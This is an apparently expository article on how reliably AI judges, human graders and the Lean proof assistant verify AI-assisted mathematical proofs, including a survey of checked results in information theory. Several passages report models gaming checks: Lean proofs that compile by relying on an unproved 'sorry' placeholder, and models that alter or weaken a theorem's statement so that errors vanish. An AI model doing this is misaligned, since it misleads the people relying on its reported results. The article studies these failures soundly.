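The chance that a passed proof is valid depends on what share of the proofs being checked are valid. Given how often GPT-5.5 passes valid and invalid proofs, if half of the proofs it checks are valid, about 75 percent of those it passes will be valid. If only one in ten is valid, that drops to about 25 percent. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts read 44 proofs of research-level lemmas, all of which a judge model had passed. They agreed with the judge on 67 to 83 percent of the proofs, depending on which model had written them.

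When several models judge a proof, a stricter voting rule passes fewer invalid proofs but rejects more valid ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap models judge 1,000 olympiad solutions using a reference proof and a marking scheme. When all three had to pass a solution, 85.5 percent of the solutions they passed had also passed human grading. A majority vote let through more invalid solutions but kept 91.2 percent of the valid ones.

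Making the judge examine every step can help too, though it also makes the judge more pedantic. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs, ten of which had planted flaws. Ordinary prompts missed the flaws. A stepwise method caught all ten flawed proofs, but it passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. In one false alarm, it objected to dividing by a matrix's diagonal entries because they could be zero under the stated definition. The human expert had assumed that they were positive, as they usually are in that field. A stricter reader might count that unstated assumption as a dropped condition.

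### Proposing an error, then testing it

Checking a suspected error is often easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system, OSVerify, around this idea. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in successively smaller parts of it. A validator receives the full proof with one proposed error at a time and classifies it 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. If the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold, the system rejects the proof.

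Each method in the comparison could reject at most 5 percent of the valid proofs. On solutions to First Proof problems, GPT-OSS-120B caught 36 percent of the invalid proofs when it voted 16 times on each whole proof. It caught 58 percent when it worked as both proposer and validator, and 62 percent after the validator was trained further.

If 5 percent of the proofs are valid, someone who reads only the proofs that pass has to read about 14 with voting to find each valid one, and about 9 with the untrained version of OSVerify. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they report results, so the catch rates on new proofs could be somewhat lower.

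They also ran the system with stronger models on 11 of the preprints that OpenAI released in October 2026. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of these preprints survived revision, but those of some others from the release did not. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

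OSVerify found a mistake in a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after human checks and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that those rounds used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while OSVerify ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the mistake, all 12 would miss it only about 1 percent of the time. Either the mistake was exceptionally hard to see, or repeated reviews tend to miss the same errors. OSVerify's own developers report these cases, which don't show how many mistakes it missed.

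### A flaw in a cryptography proof

Woodruff and colleagues describe a review in which the model found a fatal error in a human-written preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. The preprint claimed a long-sought construction of a SNARG, a very short certificate that lets anyone quickly check that a statement is true. Its security was supposed to rest only on learning with errors, a standard cryptographic assumption thought to withstand quantum computers.

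The researchers did not just ask a Google model to check the proof, because they had found that such requests often produce superficial reviews. Their prompt had five steps:

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticise that review, verify every derivation in it and look for hallucinated errors.
3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticise the revision in the same way, and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
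5. Write a final review.

The flaw concerned "shadows", short digests of a longer proof. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, which means that if two valid proofs look the same in the part under inspection, their shadows must be identical for every random choice made in computing them. The construction achieved only statistical consistency, in which the shadows match for almost every random choice.

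The exceptions matter because an adversary can search for them. Suppose two 1,000-bit proofs differ in one bit outside the inspected part, and the shadow is one bit from a random position. The shadows match at 999 of the 1,000 positions, so a random choice will almost never expose the difference, but an adversary can choose the position where they differ. The preprint's security argument assumed that the shadow was unique, and without that guarantee someone might forge a certificate for a false statement. ChatGPT's First Proof solution about invariant distributions failed in much the same way, by replacing "almost every" with "everywhere".

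Two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, independently reviewed the preprint and the model's report. They confirmed that the flaw was real and that the main theorem did not follow. They also noted that the report included some less relevant complaints. Guan and Yogev acknowledged the error and added a note in red to the preprint. Both also co-authored the paper by Woodruff and colleagues.

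The case shows that a model can find a deep error that human readers had missed. It is weaker evidence for the five-step prompt, because Woodruff and colleagues describe no trial of a simpler prompt on the same preprint and do not count the false alarms. The experts were also needed to pick out the one complaint that mattered.

### Counterexamples in arXiv papers

A larger survey looked for false theorems in papers on the preprint server arXiv. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from each paper and searched for explicit counterexamples. A later stage verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

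| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks some researchers had probably already checked the later papers with AI and corrected what it found, as colleagues have told Gehrunger they do. But over a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged some use of AI, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. If so, part of the apparent improvement would come from the model missing more errors. Planting known errors in papers written with and without AI, then comparing how many the model finds in each, would help to separate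 the two explanations.

The fall in major errors is also based on very few papers. The 1.5 percent is two papers out of 137, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Chance alone would rarely cause such a drop, but the true rate for the later months could still be as high as about 5 percent. The evidence for the rise in papers with no counterexample is stronger.

A search for counterexamples can expose a false theorem, including one that lacks a condition, but it cannot expose a faulty proof of a true theorem. For example, x² + 1 is greater than x for every real x, so the search would find no counterexample even if the proof were wrong. A search can also miss counterexamples, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

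Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed certain maps, although the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. In other papers, the AI found counterexamples to published theorems. This is encouraging, but Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it didn't flag.

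### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

In a test by Dekoninck and colleagues, three of the four models judged their own proofs less accurately than they judged any other model's. The last column is a simple average over the other three models.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on the other models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
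| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Each figure is probably based on a few dozen proofs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The figures also combine missed errors with false alarms, and all four models are from 2025.

A model that cannot solve a problem is likely to misjudge any solution to it, including its own, so it can appear to favour its own work without being biased towards it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing each judge with others of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, about 99 percent of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

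Other studies do find that some models favour their own answers, though not on whole proofs. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than other models' 73 percent of the time, when they were actually better 66 percent of the time. The larger models in that study were more accurate judges overall, but were especially poor at recognising their own mistakes, even when shown a better answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on general writing tasks and found that eight favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work and three did neither.

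Using a different model as the judge is therefore a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. The 12 rounds of review that missed the mistake in the Manin constant paper used models from two companies.

### How reliable are human graders?

The human labels in these studies contain errors too. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges, all of them former International Mathematical Olympiad participants or finalists in their national selection, grade 5,062 proofs. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

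(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The true error rate may be higher than 5 percent, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error agree with each other.

Graders have more room to disagree when they give marks than when they only judge a proof correct or incorrect. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts gave the same mark to 58 percent of the solutions, and marks within one point of each other to 85 percent.

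Dekoninck and colleagues do not report the time spent on each proof, but each judge made about 430 assessments on average over four weeks. Even at eight hours a day, seven days a week, that allows at most about half an hour per proof. The judges often had an official solution to compare with, and after the first few hundred proofs they also had a list of possible flaws from o4-mini. They said the list made them faster and better at finding errors. It did not noticeably increase their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts, so it does not seem to have biased them. For comparison, GPT-5 cost about 40 cents per proof.

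Research proofs take far longer to check, though nobody seems to have measured how long. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks, whereas checking a specific objection, such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2", takes a few minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on open problems, calls verifying proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive".

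*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician could spend every day reading them, mostly confirming correct work, and still miss the one subtle error. This thought experiment explains why a judge that points to a specific error saves more human time than one that gives only a verdict.

### Errors that referees miss

Peer review lets some false statements through even at the most prestigious mathematics journals. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI audit of theorems from 50 papers. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and an expert would probably supply them without noticing. A model that quotes such a theorem word for word could still apply it to a case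 the authors never intended.

Estimates of serious errors are much less reliable. The Shape of Code blog post *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs* cites a sample of 51 reviews of published proofs, about a third of which reported serious errors that were not easy to correct. Reviewers may be more likely to write about flawed proofs, so the sample is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

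In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of the 316 problems that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on artificial intelligence. But they sometimes disagreed about whether a mistake was substantive.

People can also confirm a result without checking all of its proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results. Other work had confirmed OpenAI's claim that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false, but by September 10 nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result, which gives an infinite family. For another of the ten results, follow-up work dealt with the case of equality but did not verify the proof of the inequality.

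### Does polished writing hide errors?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether polished AI text makes errors harder for people to see, but indirect evidence suggests it might.

Readers normally use an author's stated doubts to find weak points in a proof, but proofs written by models seldom include any. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 that acknowledged the problem had not been solved, all but five of them from o3. Length may also make errors harder to find, although an explicit calculation is easier to check than a missing one. Petrov and colleagues used a model to shorten correct solutions without changing the argument, and found that those by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary.

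A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether polished writing makes errors harder to find. Researchers would plant the same error in a plain and a polished version of a proof, give each mathematician one version at random, and record how many find the error and how long they take. They would also need error-free proofs in both styles, because readers who distrust polished text might raise more false alarms.

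## Who checked the recent AI-assisted results in information theory?

Tian and Narayanan rate 24 recent results in information theory that researchers obtained with AI. A proof assistant checked the reasoning behind seven, and authors, collaborators or other experts checked another seven. For nine, the public disclosures don't show who checked the reasoning, if anyone did. The remaining result, an approximation of the capacity of the deletion channel, has the lowest rating because its author reportedly did not fully understand the proof. None of the 24 has a clear record of a complete check by an expert outside the project.

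### Separate scales for reasoning and computation

In many proofs in the field, an argument in ordinary mathematics reduces the theorem to a finite list of facts, such as a billion inequalities between numbers, and a computer then checks the list. Tian and Narayanan rate the argument and the computer check separately.

| Level | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all the essential steps | The proof does not depend on any |
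| 1 | Authors or collaborators checked every step | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations or plots |
| 2 | A qualified expert outside the project checked the proof | A rigorous certificate, for example from exact arithmetic |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or a proof assistant verified it |

A zero for reasoning is a warning, but a zero for computation only means that there was nothing to certify.

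Readers of a traditional paper can usually assume that the authors checked the proof, because they wrote it. That assumption is weaker when a model wrote much of the argument. Tian and Narayanan therefore require evidence of a check for level 1, and do not count a statement that the authors accept responsibility for the paper. Several results are unrated because of this rule.

If a proof needs both parts, the theorem is only as trustworthy as the weaker one, which Tian and Narayanan call the weakest indispensable link. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and a computer can verify all 40 cases exactly. If a proof claimed that these cases imply all the others, the computation would deserve a high rating, but the theorem would be false, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41².

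### Checks by authors and other experts

Vincent Tan's work has one of the clearest records of an author checking the results. Tan's two preprints describe how quickly codes can approach the limits of a Gaussian multiple-access channel, where two senders transmit to one receiver through Gaussian noise, as the messages get longer. For example, when the error probability is below one half, a suitable mixture of power settings outperforms earlier constant-power schemes, and Tan proves a matching upper limit.

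Tan used AI models to explore proof strategies, formulate lemmas and look for gaps. In both preprints, he states that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version. Tian and Narayanan call this statement unusually explicit. They rate the reasoning at level 1, and the proofs do not depend on any computation. "Independently" presumably means without relying on the models. Tan was still checking his own work, and an author can overlook a flaw in an argument they helped to develop.

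Rewriting a proof is another way to check it. Under Wu's guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol found a proof that answered a question about the entropy of certain random bits. Wu then simplified the approach, worked out a self-contained proof and wrote the paper. Tian and Narayanan point out that reconstructing a proof this way can reveal a missing quantifier, an unstated condition, or a program that tests something other than what the theorem claims. An author who only polishes the model's text is less likely to find these errors.

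The counterexample to the optimality of Marton's bound had more reviewers, but it is unclear how independent they were. In a broadcast channel, one sender transmits to two receivers. In 1979, Katalin Marton described a set of transmission rates that codes can achieve on any such channel. Huang, Liu and Liu showed in August 2026 that Marton's method is not always the best. A refutation like this needs an upper bound on what Marton's method achieves and a lower bound on what some other method achieves on the same channel. Huang, Liu and Liu's calculations use exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which is level 2 for computation.

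At a conference, Chandra Nair proposed an AI-assisted search for a counterexample. Nair and another expert, Amin Gohari, later checked non-numerical technical parts of the argument, but they had also guided the investigation. Someone who helped choose an approach may share its hidden assumptions, so Tian and Narayanan rate the reasoning as level 1 or 2.

Two groups refuted the undirected multiple-unicast conjecture at about the same time, each with its own network in which combining messages along the way beats sending them separately. Braverman and He checked their proof themselves, and an exact program confirmed that every receiver can decode its message. Zhang, Li and Li verified their counterexample in Lean. If either network were flawed, the other would still refute the conjecture.

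### A deletion-channel bound checked in Lean

The binary deletion channel removes each transmitted bit with probability d and leaves no gap. If it deletes the second and fifth bits of 101100, the receiver gets 1110 and cannot tell which positions are missing. Researchers have studied the channel's capacity since the 1960s, but nobody has found an exact formula.

*A New Upper Bound on the Binary Deletion Channel Capacity* (Soysal, 2026) proves that the capacity is at most (1 − d)/4 when the deletion probability d satisfies 0.65 ≤ d < 1. At d = 0.7 this is 0.075 bits per transmitted bit, while the best earlier bound was about 0.107. Soysal used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but does not describe what each model did.

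The proof assigns every possible output a description length and compares the average length with the output's entropy. It then bounds how much the difference can grow when the input gets one bit longer. This reduces the theorem to about 8.6 billion inequalities, one for each combination of a 26-bit stretch of input, a new bit and one of 64 contexts. Exact integer arithmetic confirms them.

The reduction itself leaves plenty of room for error. Suppose the input is a single 0 and d = 0.5. The output is either empty or 0, with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. If we put another 0 in front, the outputs "empty", "0" and "00" have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits. An easy mistake is to add a full bit of entropy for whether the new 0 survives, which gives 2 bits. That total is too high because an output of 0 can now result from the loss of either bit.

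Soysal warns against using 1 bit in place of 0.5 for the increase in entropy. The proof needs a lower bound on that increase, so the larger number would make the step false and could make the final capacity bound too low. Exact arithmetic later in the proof would not reveal the error.

Lean would reject the step, because Soysal formalised the reduction as well as the calculation. The formal theorem concerns the capacity itself, and Lean verifies the numerical certificate as part of the proof. Tian and Narayanan rate both parts at level 3. People still have to check mainly whether the formal definitions match the intended ones.

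### A capacity approximation that its author did not fully understand

Soysal's bound covers only high deletion probabilities. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds for every deletion probability d from 0 to 1. If the proof is right, the midpoint between them is always within 0.0095 bits of the capacity. At d = 0.5, the capacity would lie between 0.1145 and 0.1302 bits, whereas earlier work had placed it between 0.1103 and 0.1896.

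Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered the research, working with agents based on the same three models that Soysal used. The agents developed the arguments, designed and ran the numerical checks, reviewed the proofs and drafted the manuscript. The recorded project began on August 25, and the numerical certificate was complete by September 10.

According to Tian and Narayanan, Papailiopoulos described in a Substack post how the agents audited one another, and said that he did not fully understand the proof. They infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning, and call the result provisional. The computation gets a 2 because the repository contains rigorous certificates.

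A simpler method would in principle give the same accuracy. One could calculate the best possible mutual information for blocks of n bits, which exceeds the capacity by at most log₂(n + 1)/n per bit. Blocks of 512 bits would be long enough, but there are 2⁵¹² possible inputs of that length. The agents therefore needed a more elaborate reduction. For most upper bounds, it has five steps:

1. Show that it is enough to consider stationary inputs, whose statistics are the same at every position.
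2. Write the mutual information as the output's entropy minus the entropy that remains when the input is known. Bound the first from above and the second from below.
3. Express both bounds in terms of a few consecutive surviving bits. These may come from anywhere in the input, so replace the distant part of the input with a finite list of cases.
4. Check an inequality for every case by computer, and round every result in the safe direction.
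5. Extend the bounds at particular values of d to the values in between.

For one bound at d = 0.6, step 4 involves about 1.07 billion inequalities. The certificates show that these inequalities hold, and exact arithmetic confirms the calculations in step 5. But the certificates don't show that steps 1 to 3 are valid, or that the inequalities in step 4 are the ones a proof needs.

A proof can calculate a number exactly and still reach a false conclusion about the capacity if it relates the two incorrectly. Suppose the sender transmits only one bit, with d = 0.5. The receiver knows the bit if it arrives and learns nothing if it doesn't, so the maximum mutual information is exactly 0.5 bits. In a long transmission the receiver also has to work out where bits are missing, and by the earlier upper bound the capacity is at most 0.19 bits. So 0.5 is a valid but weak upper bound. A proof that used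 it as a lower bound would contain a reversed inequality, and recalculating the 0.5 more precisely would not reveal the error.

Step 5 also depends on applying a result in the right direction. It uses a known theorem that the capacity divided by 1 − d never increases as d increases, so an upper bound of 0.1302 at d = 0.5 gives an upper bound of (0.4/0.5) · 0.1302 ≈ 0.104 at d = 0.6. If a proof applied the theorem towards smaller values of d, it would get an upper bound of (1/0.5) · 0.1302 ≈ 0.26 at d = 0. This mistake would be easy to spot because a channel that deletes nothing is known to have a capacity of 1 bit, but a mistake in steps 1 to 3 might not contradict any known value.

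Papailiopoulos draws the same distinction in the paper and does not claim that a proof assistant has checked the mathematical arguments or the checking programs. On September 15, a complete rerun of the eight numerical components reproduced the bounds in about two hours and fifty minutes, with one restart because the disk was too full. Such a rerun can detect corrupted files or a calculation that never finished. But it used the project's own programs, so it would repeat any error in their design, and it did not test the reduction.

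Agents reviewed the reduction and may have caught many errors. But several agents can overlook the same mistake, as happened when 12 rounds of AI review missed the error in the Manin constant paper. Models also reviewed the arguments in another surveyed project, on the Fourier entropy of threshold functions, but Tian and Narayanan did not count those reviews as independent expert verification.

Comparing the new upper bounds with earlier lower bounds is a modest test, since a false upper bound might fall below a rate that some code is known to achieve. The new bounds stay above the earlier lower bounds that Papailiopoulos lists. At d = 0.1, for example, the new upper bound is 0.5724 and the best earlier lower bound is 0.5638. This rules out some large errors but cannot confirm the improvement, because the earlier results also allow a capacity as high as 0.6577.

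Soysal's theorem similarly tests the lower bounds. At d = 0.7, its Lean-checked upper bound is 0.075, and Papailiopoulos places the capacity between 0.0513 and 0.0665. The two results are compatible, but Soysal's does not confirm the tighter upper bound of 0.0665.

An expert could settle the matter by checking the reduction, or someone could formalise it. Soysal has already formalised a similar proof, which uses a different reduction and billions of numerical inequalities. The survey rated the version that was public before October 25, so a later check or correction could change the rating.

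### Separate proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture

The Courtade–Kumar conjecture is better supported because several proofs of it have passed a Lean check. The survey covers the first five proofs below. Kramer and Saglam's paper came later, so its row is based only on their own account.

| Proof | Who or what checked the reasoning | How the essential computations were certified |
|---|---|---|
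| Chen and colleagues | Lean | Lean |
| Mahdavifar and Beirami, one-bit theorem | Lean | None needed |
| OpenAI, information contraction | Lean | Not rated |
| Vu and Tran | Not established | Exact fractions and interval arithmetic |
| OpenAI, full Hellinger inequality | Not established | Not rated |
| Kramer and Saglam | Not stated | A few bounds with exact fractions, printed in the paper |

The proof by Chen and colleagues depends on interval calculations over many small regions, so they needed Lean to check those as well as the reasoning. They report that Lean verified everything, including the numerical certificates. They also wrote a short note explaining the main ideas, which are hard to extract from the long paper and its supplement.

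Mahdavifar and Beirami relied on AI systems for the detailed derivations and contributed high-level direction, feedback and a final review. It is hard to tell from that description how thoroughly anyone checked the proof, but their revised paper links to a Lean version, which settles the question for the one-bit theorem.

The rest of their paper has weaker support. Tian and Narayanan do not rate the reasoning behind the counterexamples with eight or more output bits, and their conjecture about two to seven bits rests partly on simulations. A single label for the whole paper, such as "verified in Lean", would therefore be misleading.

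Vu and Tran rigorously certified their computations and accepted responsibility for the paper, but did not explicitly say that they had checked all the reasoning. The other proofs leave no real doubt that the theorem is true, but they do not show that every lemma in Vu and Tran's argument is true, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one.

The same caution applies to the short proof by Kramer and Saglam, who obtained it with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and do not say who checked it. Their bound Q is stronger than the conjecture, so the Lean proofs of the conjecture do not confirm the bound. Because the proof is short, other mathematicians should at least find it easier to check.

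A formal check of one result can easily make another seem verified, as OpenAI's two manuscripts show. An internal model produced both, and the company released them in the same collection. One proves a result about information contraction that includes the Courtade–Kumar inequality, and OpenAI's notes describe a Lean proof of it. The other claims to prove the full Hellinger conjecture, a stronger inequality that implies Courtade–Kumar. The Lean proof does not cover the Hellinger conjecture, and Tian and Narayanan found no record of a complete human check.

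The truth of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture does not confirm the Hellinger manuscript's claim, because the claim implies the conjecture and a false statement can have true consequences. According to Kramer and Saglam, the manuscript also relies on a computer to verify numerical inequalities, so a reviewer would need to check both those calculations and the argument that leads to them.

A weaker Hellinger inequality does have a fully formally checked proof. Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos reduced it to an inequality in three real variables, which they proved with help from GPT models over long discussions. They wrote the formal theorem statements themselves, then supervised OpenAI's Codex as it wrote the Lean proofs. Lean also verified the finite computations.

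### What the survey leaves out

The 24 entries are not a representative sample. Tian and Narayanan found most of them through an AI-assisted search of information theory preprints posted before October 25, 2026, then selected illustrative cases and added OpenAI's two manuscripts. The share with a Lean proof could be higher or lower among all AI-assisted papers in the field.

The ratings also depend on what researchers disclosed. Authors who checked every line but did not say so look the same as authors who checked nothing. Tian and Narayanan mark some ratings as inferred, including the lowest one. Papailiopoulos's remark is good evidence that the author had not verified the whole proof, but weaker evidence that no one else had.

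The survey is not entirely independent of the work it rates. One of the rated results is Tian's own, and Tian and Narayanan thank Gohari, Nair, Mahdavifar and Tan for comments on the article. These four were well placed to correct mistakes about their work, but they also had an interest in how it was described. AI systems directed by Tian and Narayanan helped to propose and refine the classifications.

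Tian and Narayanan invite corrections through a public website. For some of the nine unrated results, one sentence from their authors saying who checked the proof and how much of it they checked might be enough to assign a level.

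## Does formal verification make human checking unnecessary?

People don't need to check the steps of a formally verified proof if they only want to know whether the formal theorem is true. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one. In studies from 2026, the share of formal statements that failed this test ranged from a few percent or less to about a third. A formal proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct, and it may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

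### How Lean rejects the three errors

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) points out that mathematicians do not write this way. Lean makes such proofs practical because a computer handles the small steps. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

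*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) states the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means as a Lean theorem. The theorem works like a function that takes two numbers, a and b, along with a proof that each is at least 0, and returns a proof that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

Lean rejects a misapplied theorem because the proof of one of its hypotheses is missing. To use this theorem for a = b = −1, a model would need a proof that −1 is at least 0. A model cannot misquote the theorem either, because Lean looks up the stored statement by name. Gemini could have entered its false version of the Bonami–Beckner bound as a new lemma, but Lean would not have accepted it without a proof.

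A proof checker rejects a reversed inequality because "x ≤ y" and "y ≤ x" are different statements, and a proof of one can't be used where the next step needs the other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list a similar failure in their Lean data, in which an equation is applied in the wrong direction.

Lean also keeps track of the problem's constraints. If x and y are whole numbers with x + y = 5, a proof cannot set both to 2.5. A proof may ignore a condition, but it then has to work for the cases the condition would have excluded, so if Lean accepts the proof, the condition was unnecessary.

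Lean allows a placeholder, "sorry", that assumes a step without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled without errors. The audit rejected 19 of them for relying on this placeholder. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and a finished proof usually depends on only three standard axioms, so the placeholder is easy to detect.

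### Statements that say the wrong thing

Omitting a condition often makes a statement false and therefore unprovable. For example, −p log₂ p is at least 0 for every probability p. Without the condition 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, the formal version fails at p = 2, where the value is −2. Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a formal version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

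Contradictory conditions are more dangerous, because they make any conclusion provable. Suppose a theorem assumes that two different outcomes of one experiment each have probability at least 0.6. Their probabilities would add up to at least 1.2, but the total cannot exceed 1. Lean would therefore accept a proof that the experiment's outcome has an entropy of 1,000 bits, or of −1,000. Asking for one example that satisfies all the conditions would expose the problem.

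Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 and log 0 to 0. This does no harm to entropy, where an outcome with probability 0 should contribute nothing. Relative entropy is less forgiving. It measures how far one distribution p is from another, q, by adding up p · log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. It is never negative, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads. A formal version that simply copies the formula gives

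½ · log₂(½/1) + ½ · log₂(½/0) = −½ + ½ · log₂ 0 = −½.

Lean would therefore accept a proof that this relative entropy is negative, when it should be infinite.

People can miss such conventions too. One statement in Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues' *Beyond Compilation* (2026) is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but lacks the identity. Three reviewers graded the formal translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

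A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the original. Adding a condition on a theorem's inputs weakens it, as when a model proves the inequality of means only for numbers that are at least 1. Removing a condition on the object that a theorem claims to construct also weakens it, although removing one on the inputs makes it stronger. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript that requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional and a Lean version that omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation.

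Sometimes the Lean code does not state the main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers may wrongly assume that a result with Lean code has been verified.

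### How often are formal statements unfaithful?

Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could see Lean's error messages. Two judge models compared each compiled translation with the original, and human reviewers then examined all the agent's translations that the judges rejected. In the same study, they later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one model as the judge and two others reviewing its rejections.

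In *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a GitHub user evaluated Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 textbook problems. *Paper2Lean* (2026) covers 20 research papers, with four experts as reviewers. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* provides a comparison with human work, since people wrote and reviewed its 50 formal statements before AI systems checked them for mistakes.

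| Source | Who or what wrote the statements | Unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| igorrivin | Aristotle | 33% of 823 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agent | At least 54 of 198 (27%) |
| *Annals* dataset | People | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| *Paper2Lean* | AI agents | 21 of 494 (4%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 3 of 218 (1.4%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | At least 1 of 214 (0.5%) |

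The figures for the two newest models are probably too low, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The Aristotle figure comes from someone promoting a competing tool. The types of statement also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems, but it suggests that recent models make far fewer of these mistakes.

A finished proof does not guarantee that the formal statement is faithful to the original. The most direct evidence comes from *Paper2Lean*, where all 21 unfaithful statements had complete Lean proofs. Aristotle likewise produced a complete proof for 97.6 percent of the problems. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the requirement that there be only one.

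Lean's feedback can even hide a mistake, because a model can make an error message disappear by changing what the theorem says. Zhang and colleagues found that error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that the judges rejected.

Models can help to check statements as well as write them. In the *Annals* dataset, AI audits found the 11 mistakes after people had reviewed the files. But Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 percent of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled as formalised had only a weakened formal statement. In the same test, GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only about half of the properly formalised results.

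### Comparing only the premises and conclusion

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, propose a protocol that limits the human role to the statement:

1. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A second copy accepts the proof or points to an error, and the first copy tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
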